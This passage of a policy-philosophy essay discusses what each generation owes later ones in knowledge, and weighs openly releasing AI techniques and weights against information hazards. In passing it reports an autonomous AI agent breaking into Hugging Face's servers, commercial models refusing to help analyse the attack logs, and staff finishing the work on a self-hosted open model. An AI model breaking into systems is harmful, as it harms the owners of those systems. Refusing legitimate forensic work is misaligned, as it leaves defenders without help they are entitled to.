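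A defender could measure the return differently. If the previous generation inherited 80 results and left 100, the present one might owe the same proportional increase, or 125. With only 20 new results, it would fall short even if it published them all. Or the defender could follow Pascal and deny that the 20 are wholly new, since nobody could have found them without the 100. This is plausible, but it supports only a partial claim to the 20, because the discoverers added something too, and a limited period of exclusive rights might be a fair reward for it. Indirect reciprocity is therefore a strong reason to keep public knowledge public and a weaker one to publish every new finding.

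One test in Gosseries's *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity* (2009) is whether a theory adjusts what people owe when the next generation is larger or smaller. Population growth is less of a problem for knowledge than for other inheritances, because more people can share an idea without each getting less of it. It is still a problem for skills, since a larger generation needs more teachers.

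Gosseries's last test is whether people believe in reciprocity even among contemporaries. Someone born with several severe disabilities may give society less than she receives, but few people would conclude that society owes her less care. Similarly, if a war destroyed most libraries, the survivors would have received little knowledge. If they owed only as much as they had received, they would owe little, although their successors would need knowledge more than most. Reciprocity seems to be one reason for handing knowledge on, and need must be another.

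### Losing a good that nobody can use up

Knowledge that belongs to everyone still needs someone to look after it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that the users of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems often manage them well under their own rules, without dividing them into private property or handing them to the state. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Charlotte Hess and Ostrom applied this work to knowledge. They define a commons as a resource that is shared by a group and subject to social dilemmas, in which what suits each member harms the group.

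A commons in this sense does not have to be open to everyone for every purpose. A public library, for example, lets anyone read its books but forbids tearing out pages. People who call knowledge a common inheritance can therefore accept some restrictions on its use without contradicting themselves, though they will want to know who makes the rules.

Ideas are non-rival, so use does not deplete them as overfishing can deplete a fishery. Hess and Ostrom distinguish ideas from the artefacts that carry them, such as books and files, and from the facilities that hold the artefacts, such as libraries and servers. A fire can destroy an artefact, and a budget cut can close a facility. People can also lose access to an idea that survives. When a library cancels a journal subscription, it keeps the old volumes if it bought them on paper but may lose them if it rented electronic access. Turning a shared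 resource into a controlled one in this way is called "enclosure".

A knowledge commons also needs people to keep contributing. Online forums depend on users who answer strangers' questions publicly, so later readers can find the answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024), examines activity on one such forum, Stack Overflow, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The comparison group was Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these forums. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and post ratings did not change significantly, so the missing posts were not just beginners'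 questions or duplicates.

The programmers who left probably did so because private answers were quicker, and many may have been better off. But private answers add nothing to the public record, which later programmers and developers of later models could have learned from. The loss to them depends on what replaces the forum. If AI systems can work out answers from documentation and by running code, an archive of old questions matters less. The archive is more useful for preserving practical experience that nobody has written down elsewhere.

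### Enclosure and the short view of the market

The US Constitution allows Congress to grant authors and inventors exclusive rights for "limited Times" to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". In *Intergenerational Progress*, Frischmann and McKenna (2011) argue that American courts and scholars have come to rely almost entirely on the market to decide what counts as progress. They consider markets inherently short-sighted, and unborn people cannot buy anything. In the old image of a dwarf on a giant's shoulders, the present generation is the dwarf and its predecessors are the giant. They say the market sends the giant down whichever path the dwarf wants. The dwarf sees more than if the giant stood still, but another path might have been better for both the dwarf and later generations.

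Frischmann and McKenna find nothing in the Constitution's text that requires this approach. Some founders were more concerned with education, and one of them, James Wilson, considered the "cultivation & improvement of the human mind" the noblest object of government. Frischmann and McKenna claim only that the welfare of later people matters, and that intellectual property is a particularly good way to serve it because many people can use and build on the same invention. They do not defend a particular theory of what generations owe one another. They suggest shorter terms, narrower rights and more room for people to build on protected work, together with public grants for basic research.

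Defenders of exclusive rights usually reply that without them there would be less to inherit. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court quoted with approval a lower court's statement that the profit motive is "the engine that ensures the progress of science". Frischmann and McKenna accept that markets bring progress and that later generations gain from some of it. They disagree with those defenders about which discoveries a market will fail to fund.

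A firm that wants a return of 7% a year will value $100 expected in ten years at about $51 today, and $100 expected in 60 years at less than $2. If its patent lasts 20 years, it will probably earn nothing from it in the sixtieth year anyway. The firm therefore has almost no reason to pay for research that will be useful mainly to its customers' grandchildren.

Frischmann and McKenna's remedies differ in how well they deal with short-sightedness. Shorter patent terms would free inventions sooner, which helps successors if someone would have made them anyway. But a firm with a 10-year patent has even less reason to look far ahead than one with a 20-year patent. Public research funding deals with the problem more directly, and a government that pays for research can also require the results to be open.

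### Neglect, and data for "unborn generations"

Publicly funded knowledge can still disappear because nobody looks after it. In *How will we prepare for an uncertain future*, Gomes (2025), an ecologist at the US Geological Survey, thinks climate researchers in 2100 will want today's data and code more than today's conclusions. An article gives one analysis of a dataset, but different teams often reach different results when they analyse the same data to answer the same question. Later researchers may also have methods, including AI methods, that nobody can predict. Fisheries scientists, for instance, record underwater sound and convert it into estimates of how many fish there are. The estimates are easier to share, but only someone with the original recordings can search them for a different species.

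Gomes concludes that datasets are the basic units of knowledge and arguably at least as important to preserve as the articles about them. He compares archives of data and code to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which has received more than 1.2 million seed samples as insurance for future harvests.

Present practice is much less careful. Gomes cites a search for the monitoring data that scientists collected after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. After five years the searchers had recovered only 30% of it, and they estimated that the lost data had cost $105 million to collect. In other studies, between 41% and 73% of requests for the data behind published research failed. Gomes also tracked his efforts to gather eight datasets from the US fisheries agency where he then worked. They took an average of nearly 100 days and more than 80 emails each, although the government required the data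 to be public. One of the eight was already in an open archive, and he could get it immediately without sending any emails.

That record covers a single project and measures delays to researchers who could still find the right person to ask, which will no longer be possible in 2100. Gomes points out that data "available upon request" rapidly become harder to get as they age, which seems the strongest evidence for his concern about unborn generations.

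Few climate researchers have followed his advice so far. According to Rutgers' *Scientists Recommend Steps to Strengthen Transparency of Climate Risk Research*, only 4% of 258 highly cited papers on climate risk from 2021 and 2022 shared both data and code. *Unlocking the benefits of transparent and reusable science for climate risk management*, the study behind that figure, describes the economist William Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy as a success. Nordhaus released it with open assumptions and reusable code. Other researchers have kept improving its estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases, and US regulators have used the results.

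Gomes thinks some kinds of data should often stay closed, such as health records, some data about indigenous peoples, and genetic information that could help someone engineer a virus for an attack. Some datasets are also so large that keeping them takes too much money and energy. He accepts that files put online also need to be in a format that any computer can read, with a description of how, where, when and why the data were collected. Gomes's *Do you practice open science* (2025) lists poor descriptions, missing standards and the cost of archives as the main remaining obstacles.

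The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli thinks even well-documented files can fail to give people usable knowledge. A plant-breeding station in a poor country may be able to download any number of crop genomes but lack the computers, trained staff and reliable electricity to use them. Rubin's *(Re)Conceptualizing Open Science's "Openness"* quotes Leonelli's term for this, "ineffective openness", which arises when open-science policies ignore differences in equipment, working conditions and what researchers want to study. Leonelli would define openness as "judicious connections" between researchers, who decide together what to share and why, rather than as the sharing of files.

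Leonelli's work helped inspire the Munich Manifesto for Equitable Open Research, which Rubin also quotes. Its signatories complain that the best-funded groups design the tools of open research, set the standards, and so gain most from them. They also object to companies that use AI to scrape data others have shared. A commons that is equally open to everyone can thus widen existing inequalities.

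Leonelli writes about people alive today, but later generations are in some ways worse placed than a poorly equipped laboratory. They cannot write to the person who made the dataset or ask for help with an instrument that no longer exists. The connections she recommends can reach them only through an unbroken line of teachers, curators and users who keep the knowledge in practice. Archives are still worth building, because later researchers can sometimes relearn a lost skill if the record survives, but they can never recover a record that nobody kept. Leonelli's criticism is mainly a reason not to spend the whole budget on storage.

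### Options, quality and access

The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss gave the idea of a common inheritance its best-known legal form in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). She proposed that each generation holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust and has three duties to the next.

| Duty | What a generation must do | Example for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of options | Keep resources diverse enough for later people to solve their own problems and pursue their own values | Keep several lines of research and several languages alive |
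| Conservation of quality | Pass resources on in no worse condition than it received them | Correct errors and keep files readable |
| Conservation of access | Give its own members fair access to what earlier generations left, and preserve that access for later ones | Keep public knowledge free to read and reuse |

Brown Weiss wrote mainly about the environment and cultural heritage, so the examples are not hers. *Our Posterity* (2026), an essay on the human rights of future generations, applies the duty to conserve options more widely. We cannot know what later people will want, so we owe them the means to make a world of their own choosing. Those means include knowledge as well as natural resources, buildings and institutions. A generation may use up some assets to create others, as Madison thought it could, provided the total value does not fall.

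The duties usually support one another. An open archive gives people access, lets more of them find mistakes, and preserves possibilities that its owners would have neglected. However, options and access can conflict when one person's use of knowledge can destroy something for everyone else. If a botanist finds the last wild population of a rare orchid, publishing its location gives access to every collector as well as every researcher. If collectors then dig up the plants, later generations will know where the orchid grew but will have no wild plants left.

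Genetic information that could help someone engineer a virus raises the same conflict on a larger scale, and an AI technique may too. Publishing gives later generations access to the method, but they may lose far more options than they gain if somebody uses it to cause a disaster. Secrecy also limits their options, because people who cannot study a virus cannot design a vaccine against it, and when only one company or government holds a technique, everyone else has to live with that holder's choices.

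The three duties do not settle which should give way when they conflict. *Our Posterity* offers some help, because its accounting would compare the value of the knowledge a release adds with the value of whatever it puts at risk. But the essay also notes that some scarce or irreplaceable resources are so valuable that nothing people create could make up for losing them. If a release endangers such a resource, access to the technique would be poor compensation for successors.

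## The case for releasing AI techniques openly

Supporters of open AI think later generations will usually gain more from access than they lose. They seldom write about duties to those generations, but some describe open AI as a kind of inheritance. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared in July 2026, while politicians in Washington were debating a ban on open-weight models. Its signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, write that open-source software created "a shared foundation of knowledge" for generations of American engineers, and that the country faces a similar choice with AI. Anthropic did not sign, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

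Universities and governments have made similar appeals. The Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, called in September 2026 for more American open models. The group believes these models promote competition through local control and lower costs, according to the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). In July the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing "new historical injustice in AI", according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* in Scientific American.

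Much of this debate is about finished models, but the arguments also apply to techniques, and some apply better to them.

### Checking the work and building on it

When a laboratory publishes a technique with its code and data, other researchers can repeat the experiments, correct mistakes and use the technique in their own work. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim that the new design delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing. Competitors can test that claim and, if it holds, use the design in the models that replace K3.

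Weights alone are less useful for checking. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that a model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and outsiders need information about that data to find out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Weights do make experiments easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy stays the same, while companies regularly retire hosted models and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them.

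People can also build on weights directly. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving K3 much more training. Anyone else with the weights and enough computing power can train K3 further too. Others can use a model to teach new ones through distillation, which Microsoft's letter defends as part of a long tradition of improving existing technologies. Some of a model's abilities can therefore pass into later models after people have stopped using the original.

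### Safety research outside the companies

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that developers can delude themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. If outsiders correct this bias, openness will help safety research more than it helps other research.

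Outsiders often need a model's weights to study it well. Users of a hosted model see only its answers, while researchers with the weights can examine the internal calculations that produce those answers. These researchers can also work without the company's filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

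Open-source software improves partly because outsiders find flaws and supply fixes. This works less well for model weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and resources, that fixes are often difficult, and that nobody can make users install a corrected version. Outside research on released weights may therefore mostly benefit later models. Such research also doesn't require public release, since a company could give selected researchers access, but the company could then exclude its harshest critics.

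### Control over a general technology

The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a serious power because such models increasingly affect how people find information and communicate. If many people can build or alter models, no single company can impose its rules or prices on everyone.

Variety among AI models also reduces the danger that one flaw will affect everybody. Kapoor and colleagues compare reliance on a few AI models to the widespread reliance on Intel and ARM processors that exposed a huge number of computers to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks. But open weights help only if people modify them, because unmodified copies all have the same flaws.

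For small organisations, this argument is stronger for weights than for techniques. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices, so a small organisation could have done little with the method alone. People who download weights avoid that expense, but they still need chips, which only a few companies supply. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running K3, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). K3's licence also leaves Moonshot some control. Under a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months.

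### Surviving the company and serving other ends

A company can withdraw a hosted model, go bankrupt or change its plans, but a method it has published remains available. According to a 2026 Financial Times headline quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, Google DeepMind had dismantled the team behind AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the team had published its work, biologists can keep using and improving the method.

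Downloaded weights also remain usable as long as someone has the file and hardware that can run it. Governments have reason to value this. Commey describes an American memorandum of June 2026 under which national security agencies must prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or substantially altering important systems. Agencies may adapt open systems when ordinary commercial access is unsuitable.

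Open release also lets people pursue aims that no company finds profitable. Mozilla gives the example of te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for it, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use a model small enough to run on a phone to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. Later generations will have needs that nobody can predict, so the freedom to adapt a technique may be worth even more to them.

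Sometimes people need a system to do what its provider forbids. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commey reports that the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves, so no outside provider saw the evidence. One incident can't show how often such refusals happen, and a private copy of a closed model might have worked just as well. Open weights also let attackers remove a model's safeguards.

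### How weights and techniques age

The arguments about control, survival and adaptation also apply to weights, but they weaken as newer models appear. Old weights can stay dangerous for longer than they stay useful. Legitimate users generally move to better models, but an attacker needs only a model good enough to defeat the target's defences. If a hospital still uses today's software in 2036, a model from 2026 that can exploit the flaws in that software will still threaten it. Kapoor and colleagues note that people already use open image models to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. People will be able to misuse the existing copies even if every later model has robust safeguards.

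People can misuse a published technique for as long as they can misuse released model weights, but they must first find the data, computing power and skill to build something with it. Someone who downloads weights can skip most of that work. There is therefore a stronger case that releasing a technique is a valuable bequest, for most techniques, than there is for releasing the weights of a highly capable model.

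### Bostrom on the short and long run

When Bostrom wrote in 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI work at conferences. Bostrom usually used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly and freely. In the short run, this lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, since so much was already public.

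Over a longer period, openness also affects how much research firms do. Bostrom thought one laboratory's decision to publish more would plausibly speed up progress, while a rule requiring every laboratory to do so might slow it by reducing the profit from new ideas. Firms would still have some incentives to do research under such a rule. Firms that do original research are better at using other people's discoveries, and they have a head start while competitors copy theirs. They can also hire better researchers, who want to publish to build their reputations.

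Bostrom's long-run concerns were how to make extremely advanced AI do what its designers intend and how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. Openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolised the benefits. But it would also bring competitors closer together, so the leader could not pause without losing the lead. Suppose a safety measure takes six months of extra work once the rest of the system is ready. A developer that is a year ahead can do the work and still finish first. With a lead of one month, it would fall behind any competitor that skipped the measure.

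Bostrom assessed each kind of openness separately.

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Beneficial in the near term, but possibly harmful near the arrival of very advanced AI, because it removes the option of pausing |
| Safety methods | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
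| Goals and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust between competitors |

He also argued that the answer depends on whose interests count most. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about the present generation have a strong reason to want the benefits of AI quickly. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would end or permanently damage humanity's future. On that view, the argument that openness speeds up science is weaker than it first appears.

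Three things have changed since 2017. First, Bostrom's categories did not include model weights, and a company can now release a powerful model without explaining how it was made. Second, he suggested that developers might start open and close later, since early ideas would have spread anyway before the critical stage. This is less reassuring now that AI already does much of the work of AI research. Third, competition is intense even among companies that keep their best models closed. Willison reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If these companies already find it hard to slow down, more openness would do less to reduce their ability to do so, though it could still make any agreement to slow down harder to reach.

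### Risk compared with what is already available

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by their "marginal risk", the amount they add to the risk from closed models and older technology, and that critics often measured something else. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on the internet. To estimate marginal risk, an assessor identifies the threat and the likely attackers, the risk and defences that exist without open models, the evidence of added risk, how easily people could defend against it, and the main uncertainties.

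They applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six too incomplete to show added risk on their own, though not necessarily wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, they found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could run the same searches. They found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people, because open models made such images much easier to produce and existing defences were weak.

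The 2024 result on software flaws now looks outdated. It relied on the lack of known evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws, and on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, released three months later, solved 81%, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

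These figures also show a problem with the framework. A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%, so releasing K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. But K3.1 Pro was a large increase over K3. If each developer compares its model only with the latest one available, releases that each seem harmless can together increase risk a lot. Developers could reduce this problem by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed earlier date.

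Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of. It is still useful for answering anyone who blames the release of an open model for every harm the model could cause.

### Who releases weights, and who still publishes methods

Many companies now release weights, often within days of announcing a model. Commey compared five releases, and the table adds K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the K3.1 Pro weights were available by 5 November.

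| Model | Developer | Year | Time from announcement to full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 264 days |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 2024 | Same day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | Same day |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 2025 | Same day |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2026 | About 12 days |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give others time to study the risks. Eleven or twelve days leaves little time for that. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Scientific American. OpenAI and Google also offer open-weight models but keep their most capable systems private.

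Companies seem to have become less open about methods. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found that the share with at least one industry author had dropped notably since its peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers had fallen by 14% since 2020.

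A falling share does not prove that companies publish fewer papers, because academics may be publishing more. Companies may also put their work on their own websites. But other evidence also suggests that companies are becoming less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a study that found that the industry was withholding key information. In June 2026 The Information described a campaign by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, to persuade academics to publish more open research because leading AI companies were publishing less.

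The papers that companies still publish are better documented than they used to be. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests this may be because companies share code and data mainly when these no longer give them a competitive advantage. If so, the public record is losing the methods that other researchers would most like to have. Open-weight developers make up for some of this loss when they publish detailed technical reports, as Moonshot did with K3.

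### Whether commercial motives matter

Releasing weights often benefits the company that does it. Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a company use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Moonshot can still sell its own service, and wider use increases its influence. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on open weights in his first post on X. Nvidia sells many of the chips used to run such models.

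Companies also have commercial reasons to oppose openness. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that many prominent commentators have incentives to understate how capable the best open models are. According to Commey, a company may withhold a model to protect its subscription income, even when releasing it would be better for society. Commey adds that because other people bear the harm from misuse, a company may also release a model to undercut a competitor's product when it would be better to withhold it.

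A published method can be a bequest whatever its inventors' motives. Later researchers can use it whether the inventors wanted to help them, impress an employer or damage a competitor. A profitable release involves little of the sacrifice that Rawls associated with saving, but it can still leave later generations better off.

People's motives help predict what they will leave to later generations. A company that releases weights to win customers has little reason to publish its training data, keep old versions usable or pay for harms to strangers. It may also stop releasing models once it has enough computing power to serve everyone itself. Later generations therefore shouldn't rely on companies alone for open techniques, and public funding matters most for the methods and data that no company gains by sharing. If Moonshot doesn't release its next model openly, people will still have K3 and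 the report on how Moonshot built it.

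## The case that some knowledge leaves successors fewer choices, and for selective release

Critics of open release argue that some knowledge takes choices away from later generations, while supporters mostly count the knowledge that release adds. If a published method lets almost anyone cause a disaster, later generations can no longer live safely without guarding against it. They cannot undo this by forgetting the method, because somebody will have kept a copy.

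Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped found the open science movement, has come to share this worry. For most of his life he thought scientists should pursue basic research aggressively and society should restrict only its obviously harmful uses. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he wrote that he now doubts this approach should continue forever, though he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of science.

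### True information that can do harm

Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be data, such as the design of a weapon, or just an idea, since people who learn that something is possible have a reason to look for a way to do it. Even public facts can become more hazardous when someone collects them or points out which ones matter.

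*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes how an idea spread from a hint alone. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a very simple way to make a bomb, but refused to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. The hint did little damage because they had no nuclear material, which a small group of countries still controls fairly well.

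Nielsen applied the same caution when he turned a talk into *Which Future?*, cutting a section on particular viruses before publication. Everything in the section was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He noted that critics can call a warning about such dangers vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them. Readers therefore have to judge many of these warnings from general arguments and historical cases.

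### How a discovery can take options away

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns the worst information hazards. It hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no dependable institution solves global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

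Bostrom asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but nobody could have known beforehand that a bomb would take that much effort. If there had been a cheap method, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed any city.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, inexpensive method that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. To show that a civilisation could live beside one without suspecting it, Nielsen imagined a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium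 is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Their ignorance protected them only until they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, when any of them could start a fire that spread across the planet.

Once people know a recipe for ruin, they can try to defend against it. Nielsen compares this to how societies deal with fire. People build with safer materials, install alarms and pay for fire brigades, rather than trying to make matches that can't start fires. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, or more than $900 for each resident. Fire is useful enough to be worth this expense. A recipe for ruin might bring no benefit, and every later generation would still have to pay for the defences.

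Where defence is too weak, people can try to find attackers before they act, which requires surveillance. Nielsen fears a choice between recipes for ruin and a totalitarian state that watches everyone. He hopes cryptography can offer a third option. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could check an encrypted version of each order against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so that the checkers never learn what harmless customers are working on. A prototype already does some of this, but Nielsen concedes nobody yet knows how to make larger-scale surveillance both effective and safe from abuse.

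Defensive work also creates hazards. A list of dangerous sequences would be useful to an attacker, and defence programmes train experts who could misuse their knowledge. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher in the army's biodefence programme.

Some recipes might defeat every defence. Nielsen calls these "dominant", and thinks the only protection would be to avoid the branches of science that lead to them. He doesn't know whether any exist, and Bostrom was not mainly trying to show in his paper that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Nielsen has noticed that physicists and chemists tend to find the hypothesis more plausible than economists do, which he attributes to their sense of how much power in nature is still undiscovered. That is weak evidence, since a profession's intuitions can be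 wrong. But even a recipe that could not end civilisation could leave later generations fewer choices. A method that let anyone black out a city, for example, would force them to pay for defences or accept more surveillance.

### Useful and dangerous knowledge together

Nielsen thinks society can't close off the dangerous parts of science and keep the rest, because deep understanding is inherently "dual use", meaning that people can apply it for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. More generally, people who learn to control a process to improve its results can often use the same control to make them worse.

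Nielsen admits that this is only a rule of thumb. It doesn't fit nuclear weapons well, because they depend on a chain reaction that suddenly becomes self-sustaining rather than on turning something up or down. He also says that whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good than harm is an open empirical question. His argument therefore shows that useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate at the level of basic theory, but not that the danger is usually greater or that a particular set of instructions is as valuable as the theory behind it.

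The order in which discoveries arrive also matters, because the same knowledge can be a tolerable bequest at one time and a terrible one later or earlier. If several countries had built an effective missile shield before any of them had long-range nuclear missiles, the missiles would have threatened far fewer people. Similarly, a virus that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that is already immune.

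Nielsen expects very advanced AI to make this problem more urgent by speeding up discovery. Laboratories might find a new danger in weeks, while the response could require laws, factories, training and international agreements, which he describes as moving at the pace of institutions rather than technology.

Still, he wrote in 2024 that he weakly believed open models were a net gain for safety while companies and governments were building closed ones, because open models let more people look for problems. He also thought that the know-how circulating among AI researchers mattered more than whether a particular company released its weights. He is concerned with the whole system of discovery, and thinks it is easier to stop investing in certain kinds of research than to prevent a single result that many groups are approaching.

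### Deutsch's reply that ignorance is the greater danger

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, would expect withholding knowledge to leave later generations less safe. According to Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defines optimism as the view that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. On this view, people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of nature allow, if they find out how. A generation that learned less to be safe would leave its successors less able to stop the next natural pandemic or an approaching asteroid.

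Deutsch also thinks that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published by Walker as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he pointed out that no one in 1900 who wanted plentiful electricity would have thought of studying the uranium atom. He was discussing limits on what a thinking machine may consider, but limits on human researchers would carry the same risk. In another interview, Walker's *Against Bayesianism*, he argued that a person would already have to know a future discovery to predict its content.

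*David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), an interview, contains two further arguments. Deutsch said that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is no guide to what to do. A planet from another galaxy might hit the Earth at half the speed of light, and an asteroid might hit it at nearly the speed of light, but without an explanation there is no reason to prepare for either. The interviewer also summarised Deutsch's objection to the precautionary principle, under which people avoid innovations they have not shown to be safe. Civilisation has never followed that principle, so adopting it now would itself be an incautious experiment.

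The objection that feared catastrophes are unexplained has some force against a general fear of recipes for ruin, but much less against withholding a particular method whose dangers specialists can explain. The argument about the precautionary principle is also weak against selective release, since scientists and governments have kept some results secret for centuries while science continued to advance.

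Deutsch himself accepts some secrecy. He distinguished halting research from keeping it secret, and said that the Manhattan Project had to be secret. He also said there might be a case for a moratorium on some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but warned that hostile groups would ignore it. His position therefore supports continuing research more strongly than it supports publishing everything.

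Publication can matter a great deal even if very few people are dangerous. He himself told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He offered this as evidence of how well civilisation teaches people to live together. In a world of eight billion, that is about 80 people. The police can cope with 80 scattered people as long as mass destruction requires a large organisation. But if each could follow a published recipe for ruin alone, and one in a hundred tried in any given year, there would be an attempt about every 15 months.

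Deutsch's answer would be to find a defence. The Covid-19 pandemic supports both sides. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed a vaccine from it within days. Many more people would have died if the scientists had kept the genome secret. But although the knowledge needed for a defence was available almost at once, the vaccine took most of a year to reach anyone outside a trial. American regulators did not authorise it until 18 December, after trials that nobody could safely have skipped, and people in many poorer countries waited much longer.

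Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, acknowledges that societies have usually dealt with problems as they arose. He estimates that for every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. That record is a good reason to expect the same of most new techniques, but it is less reassuring about attacks that spread faster than a vaccine can be tested or a law changed. The astrophysicist Martin Rees took a similar position in a debate with Deutsch. organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015) describes Rees as optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics.

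### Three results that people wanted to keep quiet, or might have

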